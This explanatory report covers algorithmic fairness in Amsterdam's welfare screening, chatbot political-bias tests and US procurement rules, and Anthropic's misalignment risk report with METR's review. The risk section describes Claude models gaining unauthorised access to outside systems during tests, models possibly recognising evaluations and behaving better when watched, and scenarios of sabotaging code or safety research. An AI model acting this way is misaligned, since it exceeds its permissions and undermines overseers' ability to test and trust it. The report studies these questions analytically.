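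Dutch equality law allows objections to a practice's purpose as well as to its result. Weerts explains that the law permits a practice that indirectly disadvantages a protected group only if it has a legitimate aim and is a suitable and necessary means of achieving it. The practice is necessary only if its benefits are in proportion to the harm and no less intrusive means would work. A fairness measure can show that a group is worse off, but a court must judge whether the disadvantage is justified. For example, screening more women than men for breast cancer produces a large difference in selection rates but is easy to justify.

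In 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a Dutch national system that profiled people to detect fraud, without relying on a measure of bias. It found that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life. Çapkurt reports that the legislation did not explain which facts could justify treating someone as a higher risk, or how the risk model worked, and that people did not learn that SyRI had processed their data. Amsterdam was much more open about Smart Check. That openness answers some of the court's concerns, but not the Council's view that the intrusion was excessive.

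Some positions fall between banning such models and only correcting them. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that has audited algorithms for government ministries, would allow profiling of welfare recipients only under strict conditions and without protected characteristics such as gender. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, Weerts says that whether to stop completely is a difficult question. She partly agrees with Amnesty International that the Dutch government has shown it cannot do this properly, but thinks it should be possible in some cases. She also doubts that a properly built and maintained system would be worth its cost.

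### Back to the caseworkers

When the city stopped the pilot, it returned to a process that it had found to be biased in its own analysis. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, said stopping was also a decision "to go back to the analog process". Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents.

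This is a strong objection to the city's reasoning, because nobody could be certain that the caseworkers did not discriminate, and the evidence suggested that they did. In the pilot, the model erred against the same two groups. If uncertainty about bias was enough to stop the model, it was also a reason to change how caseworkers screened applications. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times.

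The comparison is incomplete, however. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two. But according to the Pulitzer Center, a human reviewed each application at the same time. To find out which was fairer, the city would have needed to have the model and the caseworkers screen the same applications separately, then investigate every application that either flagged. It could also have investigated a random sample of those that neither flagged, to estimate how many errors both missed.

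Smart Check and caseworkers might not be equally acceptable even if their error rates were equal. Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients at the Amsterdam Welfare Association, feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls", making mistakes harder to correct. A model also applies the same pattern to every application, whereas caseworkers differ from one another. But the city could inspect Smart Check's inputs and rerun it on old cases, which it could not do with a caseworker's intuition.

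The objection is much weaker against the Participation Council. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, agreed that the existing process discriminated and said the Council had always thought so, so she could reject Smart Check without defending the caseworkers. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, burdensome paperwork and its distrust of recipients. IJmker recalled a colleague suggesting that the money could have paid for more staff to contact people in person. Comparing the model only with the caseworkers leaves out these alternatives.

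De Zwart proposed that the city instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. Selection would then usually benefit people, and the main failure would be missing someone who needed help. The city would still have to compare detection rates between groups and protect people's data, but someone flagged by mistake might only receive an unnecessary letter.

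## Political neutrality in chatbots: developers, governments and users define bias differently

Auditors can't check a chatbot for political bias the way Amsterdam's investigators could check a flagged application for errors, because people disagree about what an unbiased answer would be. They disagreed in the same way about the value judgements in the DEF CON challenges. Developers, the US government and users apply different tests for bias. The choice of test now affects sales, because a 2025 order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet the government's definition of unbiased.

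### One answer and four definitions

Someone who wants a neutral chatbot may want it to treat opposing requests equally, be accurate whichever side the facts favour, avoid taking sides, or seem fair to its users. A user might ask whether immigrants in the United States commit more crime than people born there, and the chatbot might answer, "No. Most studies find that they commit less."

| Definition of neutrality | Verdict on the answer | Reason |
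|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, whichever side it favours | Pass | Most research on the question does find this |
| Not taking sides | Fail | The answer supports one side in the debate over immigration |
| Equal treatment of opposing requests | Unknown | The tester also needs the chatbot's answer to an opposing request |
| Seeming fair to users | Depends on the users | People who believe the opposite may see a slant |

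If the chatbot had said only that people disagree, the first two verdicts would be reversed. Complaints of bias can also come from the other political side. A chatbot that says nuclear power causes fewer deaths than coal per unit of electricity is accurate, but some environmentalists may think it is taking the industry's side.

Equal treatment can conflict with accuracy too. A tester might request one essay arguing that immigration increases crime and another arguing that it reduces crime. The chatbot would pass if the two essays were equally persuasive, but it might have to leave out most of the research to make the first as strong as the second.

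### OpenAI's test

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* in October 2025. Its method uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, which the company took from the platforms of the main US parties and from cultural issues such as parenting. Each topic has five prompts: one neutral, one mildly liberal, one mildly conservative, and an emotionally charged one from each side. On immigration, the neutral prompt is a question about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative one is a complaint about an invasion.

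Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 thinking, grades each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1. It looks for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint, beyond disagreeing about facts;
- amplifying the political stance in the user's question;
- expressing political opinions as the chatbot's own;
- emphasising one side where several legitimate views exist and the user has not asked for just one;
- declining to discuss a political question without a valid reason.

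The older models GPT-4o and o3 had worst-case bias scores of 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The models stayed close to OpenAI's idea of objectivity on neutral and mildly slanted prompts but showed moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal prompts influenced them more than charged conservative prompts did.

OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. This figure depends heavily on which responses are included in the total, as the error rates in Amsterdam did. Most people who use ChatGPT are not asking about politics. If one response in 200 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 2% of the political ones. The estimate also requires a threshold score for signs of bias, because even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity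 scored above zero. OpenAI does not say what threshold it used.

None of the five kinds of bias in OpenAI's test concerns whether an answer is true, so a chatbot that invented one statistic for each side could do well. The test excludes web search, where bias could come from the choice of sources. OpenAI began with American English but reports early signs that the same kinds of bias matter in other regions. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* (Edwards, 2025) argues that the company's talk of objectivity does not match what its paper describes. The criticism is fair if objectivity means accuracy, because the test mostly examines how a chatbot talks to its users.

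### Anthropic's paired prompts

A month later Anthropic released a test, described in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. In each pair, the requests take opposing positions on the same topic, for example by asking for help with an essay on Democratic healthcare policy and with one on Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the answers on three measures. The first, even-handedness, is whether both answers are helpful and have similar depth and strength of evidence. The second is how often answers acknowledge opposing perspectives, and the third is how often the chatbot refuses.

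| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Under 31% | Under 9% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | Under 31% | Under 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

The entries marked "under" follow from how Anthropic ranked the models. Gemini came first for even-handedness and Llama 4 came last, but Gemini acknowledged opposing views less often than Llama 4. A buyer who cares about balance within each answer would rank the models differently from one who cares about equal help for both sides. Neither would necessarily be wrong, since someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want it to include the other side's case.

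The comparison between companies is also imperfect. Anthropic tested its own models with the system prompt from its website, which includes instructions to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably affect the results. Both companies have since released newer models, so these scores are more useful for understanding the tests than for judging current chatbots.

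### When the graders disagree

Both companies used their own models as graders, so a grader could miss a slant it shared with the chatbot. To check for this, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade some of the same answers. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. Anthropic takes this as evidence that models grade more consistently than people. But consistent graders can all make the same mistake, and some of the human graders may have disagreed because they had different views of what is fair.

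The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. For example, if a chatbot wrote a full essay for one side and only a polite remark about the topic for the other, GPT-5 might accept the pair because the remark was neutral, while Claude might reject it because only one side got help. The graders were therefore using partly different definitions of neutrality, even though Anthropic had tried to define it for them.

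A chatbot that declined every political question would satisfy someone who wants chatbots to stay out of politics, but it would do badly on OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests. OpenAI counts unjustified refusals as bias, and Anthropic requires helpful answers.

Anthropic acknowledges that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias" and that very different measures might give different results. Its test looked mainly at American politics and at single answers to short prompts, so it could not detect a slant that builds up over a long conversation. The test also gave every pair equal weight, whether or not voters care about the topic. Anthropic points out that a stricter definition can make any model fail. For example, almost no pairs would pass if both answers had to use a word like "although" within the first ten words.

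OpenAI reports in *Intellectual freedom by design* that it held feedback sessions with users and civil society organisations across the political spectrum. OpenAI may have learned of problems in these sessions that its staff would have missed, but it still decided what to measure.

### Asking users whether an answer is slanted

Westwood, Hall and a co-author asked users directly about political slant in a 2025 study. Both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in language models' answers on contentious topics, reports Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school. This is stronger evidence than complaints from Republicans alone, which might have reflected their own position, because Democrats had less reason to see such a slant.

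The study also found that many models can give more neutral answers when instructed to, and that more users trust these answers. Developers therefore have a relatively easy way to make a chatbot seem fairer.

However, users' perceptions cannot show whether an answer is accurate, because many people may be wrong about a fact. A developer who aimed only for users' trust could score better by making true but unwelcome answers vaguer. This is less of a problem for questions about values, such as whether abortion should be legal, because no fact would settle them.

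Averages can also hide disagreement. Suppose 100 people rate two answers from −2 (strongly left-leaning) to +2 (strongly right-leaning). Everyone gives the first answer 0, while 50 people give the second −2 and 50 give it +2. Both answers average 0, but everyone considers the second strongly slanted. A tester who wants an answer that both sides accept should also count how many people on each side consider it fair.

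### Why full neutrality is impossible

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines political neutrality as not favouring some political views over others, and argues that no chatbot can fully achieve it. Neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance, which some people reject. Moderate views are also political positions, so they are not neutral either. Saying nothing tends to favour whichever side is already stronger.

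Neutrality is also impossible to verify fully. Evaluators can judge an answer by its effects or by the developer's intentions, but they cannot fully know either. There are also technical obstacles, since the training data and the people who rate a model's answers may be biased. Because a model's answers vary by chance, a model that is neutral on average can still give a particular user a biased answer.

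Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways for developers to approximate political neutrality, citing the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality can be a matter of degree. They rate each for usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency (people's control over the information they get), and find that none has all five qualities.

| Approximation | What happens | Qualities it lacks |
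|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The chatbot declines to answer | Usefulness, user agency |
| Avoidance | It says something related without answering | Clarity, user agency |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable viewpoints | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | It labels the bias in its answer | Safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | It answers different kinds of users in the same way | User agency |
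| Reflective neutrality | Each user gets a system that shares their leaning | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | The developer discloses the system's overall bias | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | Different systems offer different views | Safety, clarity |

Uniform neutrality has a simple formal definition:

- M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L)

One definition of political neutrality requires a model to give roughly the same answer to a question whatever it knows about the user. OpenAI similarly wants the substance of ChatGPT's answers to stay the same however slanted the question is. But a model could meet this definition of neutrality by giving everyone the same one-sided answer.

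Avoiding a political position is difficult for a chatbot because even a factual answer can seem to take one. In an example from Fisher and colleagues, a user asks what share of the budget should go to schools. If the chatbot replies that the current share is 30%, it may seem to endorse that figure even though it hasn't recommended it.

Reasonable pluralism requires somebody to decide which views are reasonable. Including too few views leaves out people with a legitimate case, but including too many may give weak claims the same standing as strong ones. OpenAI's test requires a similar judgement, since its grader penalises one-sidedness only where several "legitimate" viewpoints exist.

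The argument that complete neutrality is impossible is a good reason to distrust any certificate that claims it. A developer still can't credibly use that argument to defend a chatbot that helps one party's supporters and refuses to help the other's, because people can recognise this unequal treatment without a perfect standard.

### What the US government asks for

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order that made neutrality a condition of selling language models to the federal government. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes him as saying Americans do not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), sets two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical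 accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

The second principle also bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A seller can meet this transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. Because this part of the order concerns intentions and openness more than results, it does not cover a slant the developer never intended, and it seems to allow a deliberate one that the developer discloses. An auditor would also have to establish what the developer intended, which Fisher and colleagues think nobody can fully do.

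The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued guidance in December. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must request four things from every seller of a language model:

- a policy on acceptable uses;
- a summary of the model, the system or its data, which often covers training, known risks and test results;
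- guides for users;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

If an agency needs more assurance, for example because the public will use the chatbot, it may request further information. This can include the system prompt, details of content filters, changes made to comply with foreign regulations, and the seller's own tests for bias. Vought gives paired prompts on political topics as an example of such a test. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, and the guidance expires after two years unless the office extends it.

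The guidance sets no minimum score for models. One seller could therefore report an even-handedness score of 95% and another a bias rate below 0.01%, and an agency would have no way to tell which model is more neutral. New York's hiring law also sets no minimum score, but it requires every employer to calculate the same ratio.

### From the order to the contracts

Agencies then had to turn the principles into contract terms. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the federal government, changed its wording twice in 2026.

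| Version | What the contractor must do | Wording on ideology |
|---|---|---|
| March draft | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure that the model follows the principles | Names DEI as a dogma |
| June draft | Ensure that the model follows the principles | Refers to "ideological dogma" in general |
| Final clause, October | Make "reasonable efforts" towards factual, objective answers | Drops the ban on partisan judgements, but the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" |

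The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) allowed the government to test models with its own benchmarks without disclosing them. According to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), the June draft required disclosure only if the government cited bias as grounds for action against a contractor. Secret benchmarks are harder to game, but contractors cannot design their models to meet them.

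Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of the June draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final version mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government may now suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed this only until the contractor had fixed the problem. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the clause took effect on 19 October and that formal rulemaking will follow, so the wording could change again.

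Other agencies chose differently. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May letter to its contracting officers, includes a clause under which models are judged by their behaviour. By default, a model must not systematically favour or disfavour "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". Contractors must test for bias, using paired prompts where feasible, and check compliance every year. The department can withhold payment from a contractor that does not correct a failure.

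Read literally, this definition conflicts with the clause's other requirement, accuracy. A chatbot that consistently says vaccines do not cause autism is accurate but disfavours a viewpoint. The department presumably wants it to keep saying so, but the clause has no rule for which requirement comes first.

The Pentagon issued its own guidance on 20 October, the day after GSA's clause took effect. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the guidance gives contracting staff templates for applying both principles and lets each part of the department adapt the language to the risks of a purchase. Compliance with the White House's directives is mandatory, but what a seller must show may vary between contracts.

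### Objections from several political directions

Conservatives who complain of left-wing bias have some evidence. The order describes a model that refused to produce images celebrating white people's achievements but produced them for people of other races. A paired test could detect this failure of equal treatment. The order also mentions a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, which resembles the complaint about Gemini's images of German soldiers. Users from both parties perceived a left-leaning slant, and OpenAI found that charged liberal prompts affected its models more than charged conservative ones.

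A liberal might reply that some answers that sound left-leaning are simply accurate. Fisher and colleagues note that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, so a chatbot that aims for balance may have to use worse sources. This reply is somewhat persuasive on factual questions, but it does not justify giving unequal help with opinion essays or slanting answers to questions of value.

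Many critics consider the order itself biased. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* asks what a ban on "ideological dogmas such as DEI" would mean in practice. The order lists unconscious bias and systemic racism as DEI concepts, although researchers study both. A chatbot that summarised this research accurately might satisfy the first principle and seem to violate the second. Supporters can answer that a user who asks about unconscious bias has prompted the discussion, which the order allows, and that the order applies only to what the government buys. They can also point out that the later guidance would cover right-wing dogmas equally. These answers are reasonable, but the order names only one side's ideas as an example of dogma.

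Civil liberties groups worry more about who decides what counts as ideological than about which side benefits. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, as saying that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". She fears that officials could label certain content ideological and then refuse to work with companies whose models produce it. The government can reply that any buyer may test what it pays for, and McSherry wants it to test models for bias. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final GSA clause leaves some room for political misuse, but less than the earlier drafts did. Publishing the benchmarks would answer much of this concern, because outsiders could see what the government counts as ideological.

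Some people on the left reject neutrality as a goal. They argue that if one group already has most of the power, a chatbot that gives both sides equal space helps that group keep it. But a chatbot that favoured the weaker side would need somebody to decide which side that is, and people disagree about this too. Two opponents in a dispute over religious schools may each believe that the other has more power. Fisher and colleagues also defend neutrality on moral grounds, because it respects people's freedom to make up their own minds.

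A libertarian might prefer to let companies build chatbots with whatever views they like and let users choose between them. Private companies have free speech rights, and Fisher and colleagues include a variety of systems among their eight approximations of neutrality. But they also cite evidence that people prefer models that reinforce their own views, so free choice could leave many users hearing only one side. People who contact a federal agency also can't choose, because they have to use the chatbot it bought.

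## Anthropic's risk report and METR's review: how much evidence is enough

People disagree about what makes a chatbot neutral, but hardly anyone disputes that an AI system should not cause a catastrophe. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. A model is misaligned if it pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the claim in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it did not think the evidence was strong enough to rule out misalignment with confidence. Both organisations wanted to avoid a catastrophe, but they disagreed about how much proof of safety is enough.

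### What Anthropic claimed

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) defines catastrophic risk as the most severe harms AI might do, such as threatening humanity's existence or destabilising global systems. In the report's scenario, an organisation such as an AI developer or a government gives a model access to important systems. The model then tampers with code, manipulates decisions or distorts safety research in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The model might have dangerous goals all the time or only in some situations, or it might make a mistake when the stakes are high.

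Anthropic rated this risk "very low but not negligible" in February and raised the rating to low in August. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. The new rating mainly concerned Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a more capable, unreleased model that Anthropic's staff used heavily. It did not cover biological weapons, which the report addresses separately and which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes as more serious.

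The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight claims. Most of them concern the models' abilities, their goals or the company's safeguards:

- **Abilities:** the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do serious harm unnoticed.
- **Goals:** severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in general, and that Anthropic has overlooked, is very unlikely.
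- **Safeguards:** monitoring and other controls are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known misalignment, or from misalignment that appears only in some situations. They are only "somewhat likely" to do so if the misalignment is both general and unknown.

In simplified form, a catastrophe requires a model that is able to cause it, has a reason to, and gets past the safeguards:

- risk = chance that the model is able × chance that an able model is misaligned × chance that the safeguards then fail

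### Why METR agreed

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, accepted the low rating mainly because they thought the models' limited capabilities, more than Anthropic's alignment training or safeguards, kept the risk low.

METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

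It matters which factor keeps the risk low, because the models' abilities are changing. In this invented example, two readers agree that today's model is very unlikely to be able to cause a catastrophe, but only one of them trusts Anthropic's evidence on goals and safeguards.

| | Trusts the evidence on goals and safeguards | Does not trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Model is able to cause a catastrophe | 1% | 1% |
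| An able model is misaligned | 5% | 30% |
| Safeguards then fail | 40% | 80% |
| Risk today | 0.02% | 0.24% |
| Risk if the first figure rises to 50% | 1% | 12% |

Both readers might call today's risk low. If the next model is much more capable and nothing else changes, one would estimate the risk at 1% and the other at 12%.

Those abilities are also getting harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed. METR could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities from these tests. It still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted earlier trends. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving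 rapidly*, had concluded that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. METR's main reason for accepting the low rating may therefore not remain valid for long, and it may be hard to tell when that changes.

### Three questions about one report

A reviewer of a safety report can judge at least three things: whether the system is dangerous, whether the developer has adequately argued that it is safe, and whether the developer's method would have detected a higher risk.

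Suppose a landlord says a boiler is safe because no tenant has complained. An engineer who knows that type of boiler may agree that it is probably safe. But the landlord's argument is poor, and waiting for complaints is a bad way to detect a carbon monoxide leak.

METR had already separated the first two questions in May, when it reviewed another part of the February report. Anthropic had argued there, partly from a survey about how people used the model, that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it.

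METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but thought Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR based its agreement on its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. If it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed. Anthropic planned changes to the public version, but METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) still found the support inadequate.

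The August report got a similar result on misalignment. It passes, according to METR's best guess, if failure means a high risk of catastrophe, but it fails if the developer has to prove that the risk is low.

The second criterion is better for deciding whether to rely on the developer's future reports, because a company that reaches a correct conclusion through poor reasoning may later use the same reasoning to reach a wrong one. However, a standard of proof can be too strict, as Amsterdam's demand for certainty about discrimination was. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. If she is right, probably no developer could confidently rule out misalignment today.

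How to act on the evidence is a separate decision. A regulator could forbid a system until its developer proves it safe, or allow it until somebody proves it dangerous. When the evidence is inconclusive, only the second rule lets the developer continue.

### How sensitive are the tests?

Finding no misalignment is reassuring only if the test would probably have found it. Let *p* be the chance that a model is misaligned before testing, and let *s* be the test's sensitivity, meaning the share of misaligned models it catches. If the test never raises a false alarm, the chance that a model is misaligned despite passing is:

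- *p* × (1 − *s*) ÷ [*p* × (1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)]

Suppose *p* is 10%. The more sensitive the test, the more a pass lowers that figure:

| Sensitivity of the test | Chance of misalignment after a pass |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 2.2% |
| 20% | 8.2% |
| 0% | 10% |

Two people can therefore accept the same test results but disagree about the risk because they disagree about how sensitive the test is. Test sensitivity was METR's main disagreement with Anthropic in a March review of an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) was concerned that models may notice when they are being tested and behave better than they otherwise would.

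Anthropic considers unknown, general misalignment "very unlikely" on the basis of four claims, which concern earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models, and its assessment of their behaviour. Each claim alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but it is reasonable to draw a stronger conclusion from all four if they would be wrong for different reasons.

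Suppose three tests each catch half of all misaligned models. If their mistakes are independent, only one misaligned model in eight passes all three, so passing lowers the 10% chance of misalignment to 1.4%. If all three miss the same models, the second and third tests add nothing, and passing lowers the chance only to 5.3%. A model that recognised tests could cause such shared mistakes. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own assessment that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

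Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of them, which the company found in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four and nothing of similar or worse severity. The number of incidents that both searches missed, if any, is unknown.

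The fourth incident dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not know about it in February, when it rated the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. The discovery suggests that sharing evidence with outsiders can help a company find its own mistakes, even before the outsiders examine it.

People can disagree about whether these incidents are evidence of misalignment. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the company told Congress the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later walked this back. The misconfiguration explains how Claude could reach real systems, but an auditor would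 also want to know whether Claude noticed that they were real and what it did next.

### Who decides that a risk is low enough?

Anthropic chose the catastrophes to assess, the meaning of "low" and the level of risk it would accept. In February it wrote that it used "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, not as any particular law defines it. It also concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test", because staying in business let it do things that might benefit the public, such as making safety practices workable and informing the world about AI.

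These benefits may be real, but the company that estimated both the benefits and the risks gains from continuing. Cotra points out that people outside AI companies would also suffer in a catastrophe, but would gain much less than the companies' employees from faster progress. She expects that including outsiders would lead to standards that trade off safety and speed differently. People also can't avoid this risk by refusing to use the product, as they might with a chatbot whose answers they considered slanted.

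Two readers could both accept Anthropic's rating of "low" even if one took it to mean one chance in 20 and the other one in 10,000. If "low" meant one chance in 1,000 of an event that killed a billion people, the expected number of deaths would be a million.

The answer also depends on whose risk the auditor counts. In February, Anthropic distinguished between how much risk its models add to that from other developers and how much risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. If ten developers each independently imposed a 1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 9.6%. A company could consider its own 1% acceptable while the public rejected the total.

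A more exact threshold would help, but it has to concern something people can measure. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic thinks AI that speeds up its own development may start to become a problem when progress is twice as fast as it was before AI accelerated it. The company said in August that its models had not reached this threshold, but that it was less confident of this than before. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed in November that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. So Anthropic and METR could disagree about whether the models had passed a limit that Anthropic itself had set.

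Crossing a threshold also matters less if it doesn't require a response. Calvin complains that the current version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Under a flexible policy, a reviewer may find the safety argument inadequate without the company having to take any particular action.

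### What outsiders can check

The examples Anthropic withheld from the August report lowered METR's opinion of the monitoring, so a reader who saw only the public version would have had too good an impression of the safeguards. Withholding such details can be legitimate, for instance if they would help someone get around the monitoring, but readers then have to trust a reviewer who has seen them.

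The value of a reviewer's opinion depends partly on the reviewer's access to evidence. For the March review, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions (METR, 2026). The October review was "relatively lightweight" and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact that review but did neither, and METR says its conclusions did not change. The right is still a problem because the public might never learn of a vetoed review.

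METR had much more access for a November study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk but acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Greater access probably made METR's judgement better informed but harder for outsiders to check.

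Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough for this role. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He argues that rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR's criticism of the August report is some evidence that it does not simply approve whatever Anthropic writes. But the criticism did Anthropic little harm, because METR still agreed that the risk was low.

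### Proposals for outside evaluators

In September Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company give outside evaluators such as METR continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and their training processes. Checking compliance is the easiest of these tasks because the company has already written the standard, though outsiders may think it too weak. Assessing alignment is more ambitious, but the evaluators would lack settled methods for it, just as the company does.

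Cotra thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because she considers the companies' current claims too imprecise for anyone to confirm or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce and publish much more evidence about the risk. Other scientists could then reach their own conclusions, companies could copy methods that work, and the public could see which evaluators investigate carefully. She expects this to help develop shared standards that authorities could enforce across the industry. Her approach is slower than issuing a verdict now, and it would require companies to reveal more than Anthropic allowed in November.

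Legislators could also decide who has to prove what. Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress that leaked in the autumn. By Calvin's account, it would override significant parts of state law and set a very high bar for the federal government to block a company from developing or releasing an AI system. Mowshowitz thinks some of its provisions are stronger than those in a rival bill, the Frontier Act. If the bar were that high, a review like METR's would probably not be enough to stop a release, because METR found the proof of safety inadequate but did not find that the system was dangerous.

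## Combining stakeholders' judgements into one verdict

Anthropic and METR could publish different opinions of the same evidence without having to merge them. A regulator or buyer usually needs a single answer, because it must either approve or reject a system. It then needs a rule for combining conflicting judgements, and two reasonable rules can produce opposite verdicts.

### Four scores and seven rules

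Suppose a city wants software to assign nursery places. An auditor asks four parties to score it from 0 to 10, where 5 or more is a pass. The city and the nurseries each give it 8, and parents who work regular hours give it 6. Parents who work night shifts give it 3, because it rarely finds them a place that suits their hours.

| Rule | How it works | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Add the scores and divide by four | Pass (6.25) |
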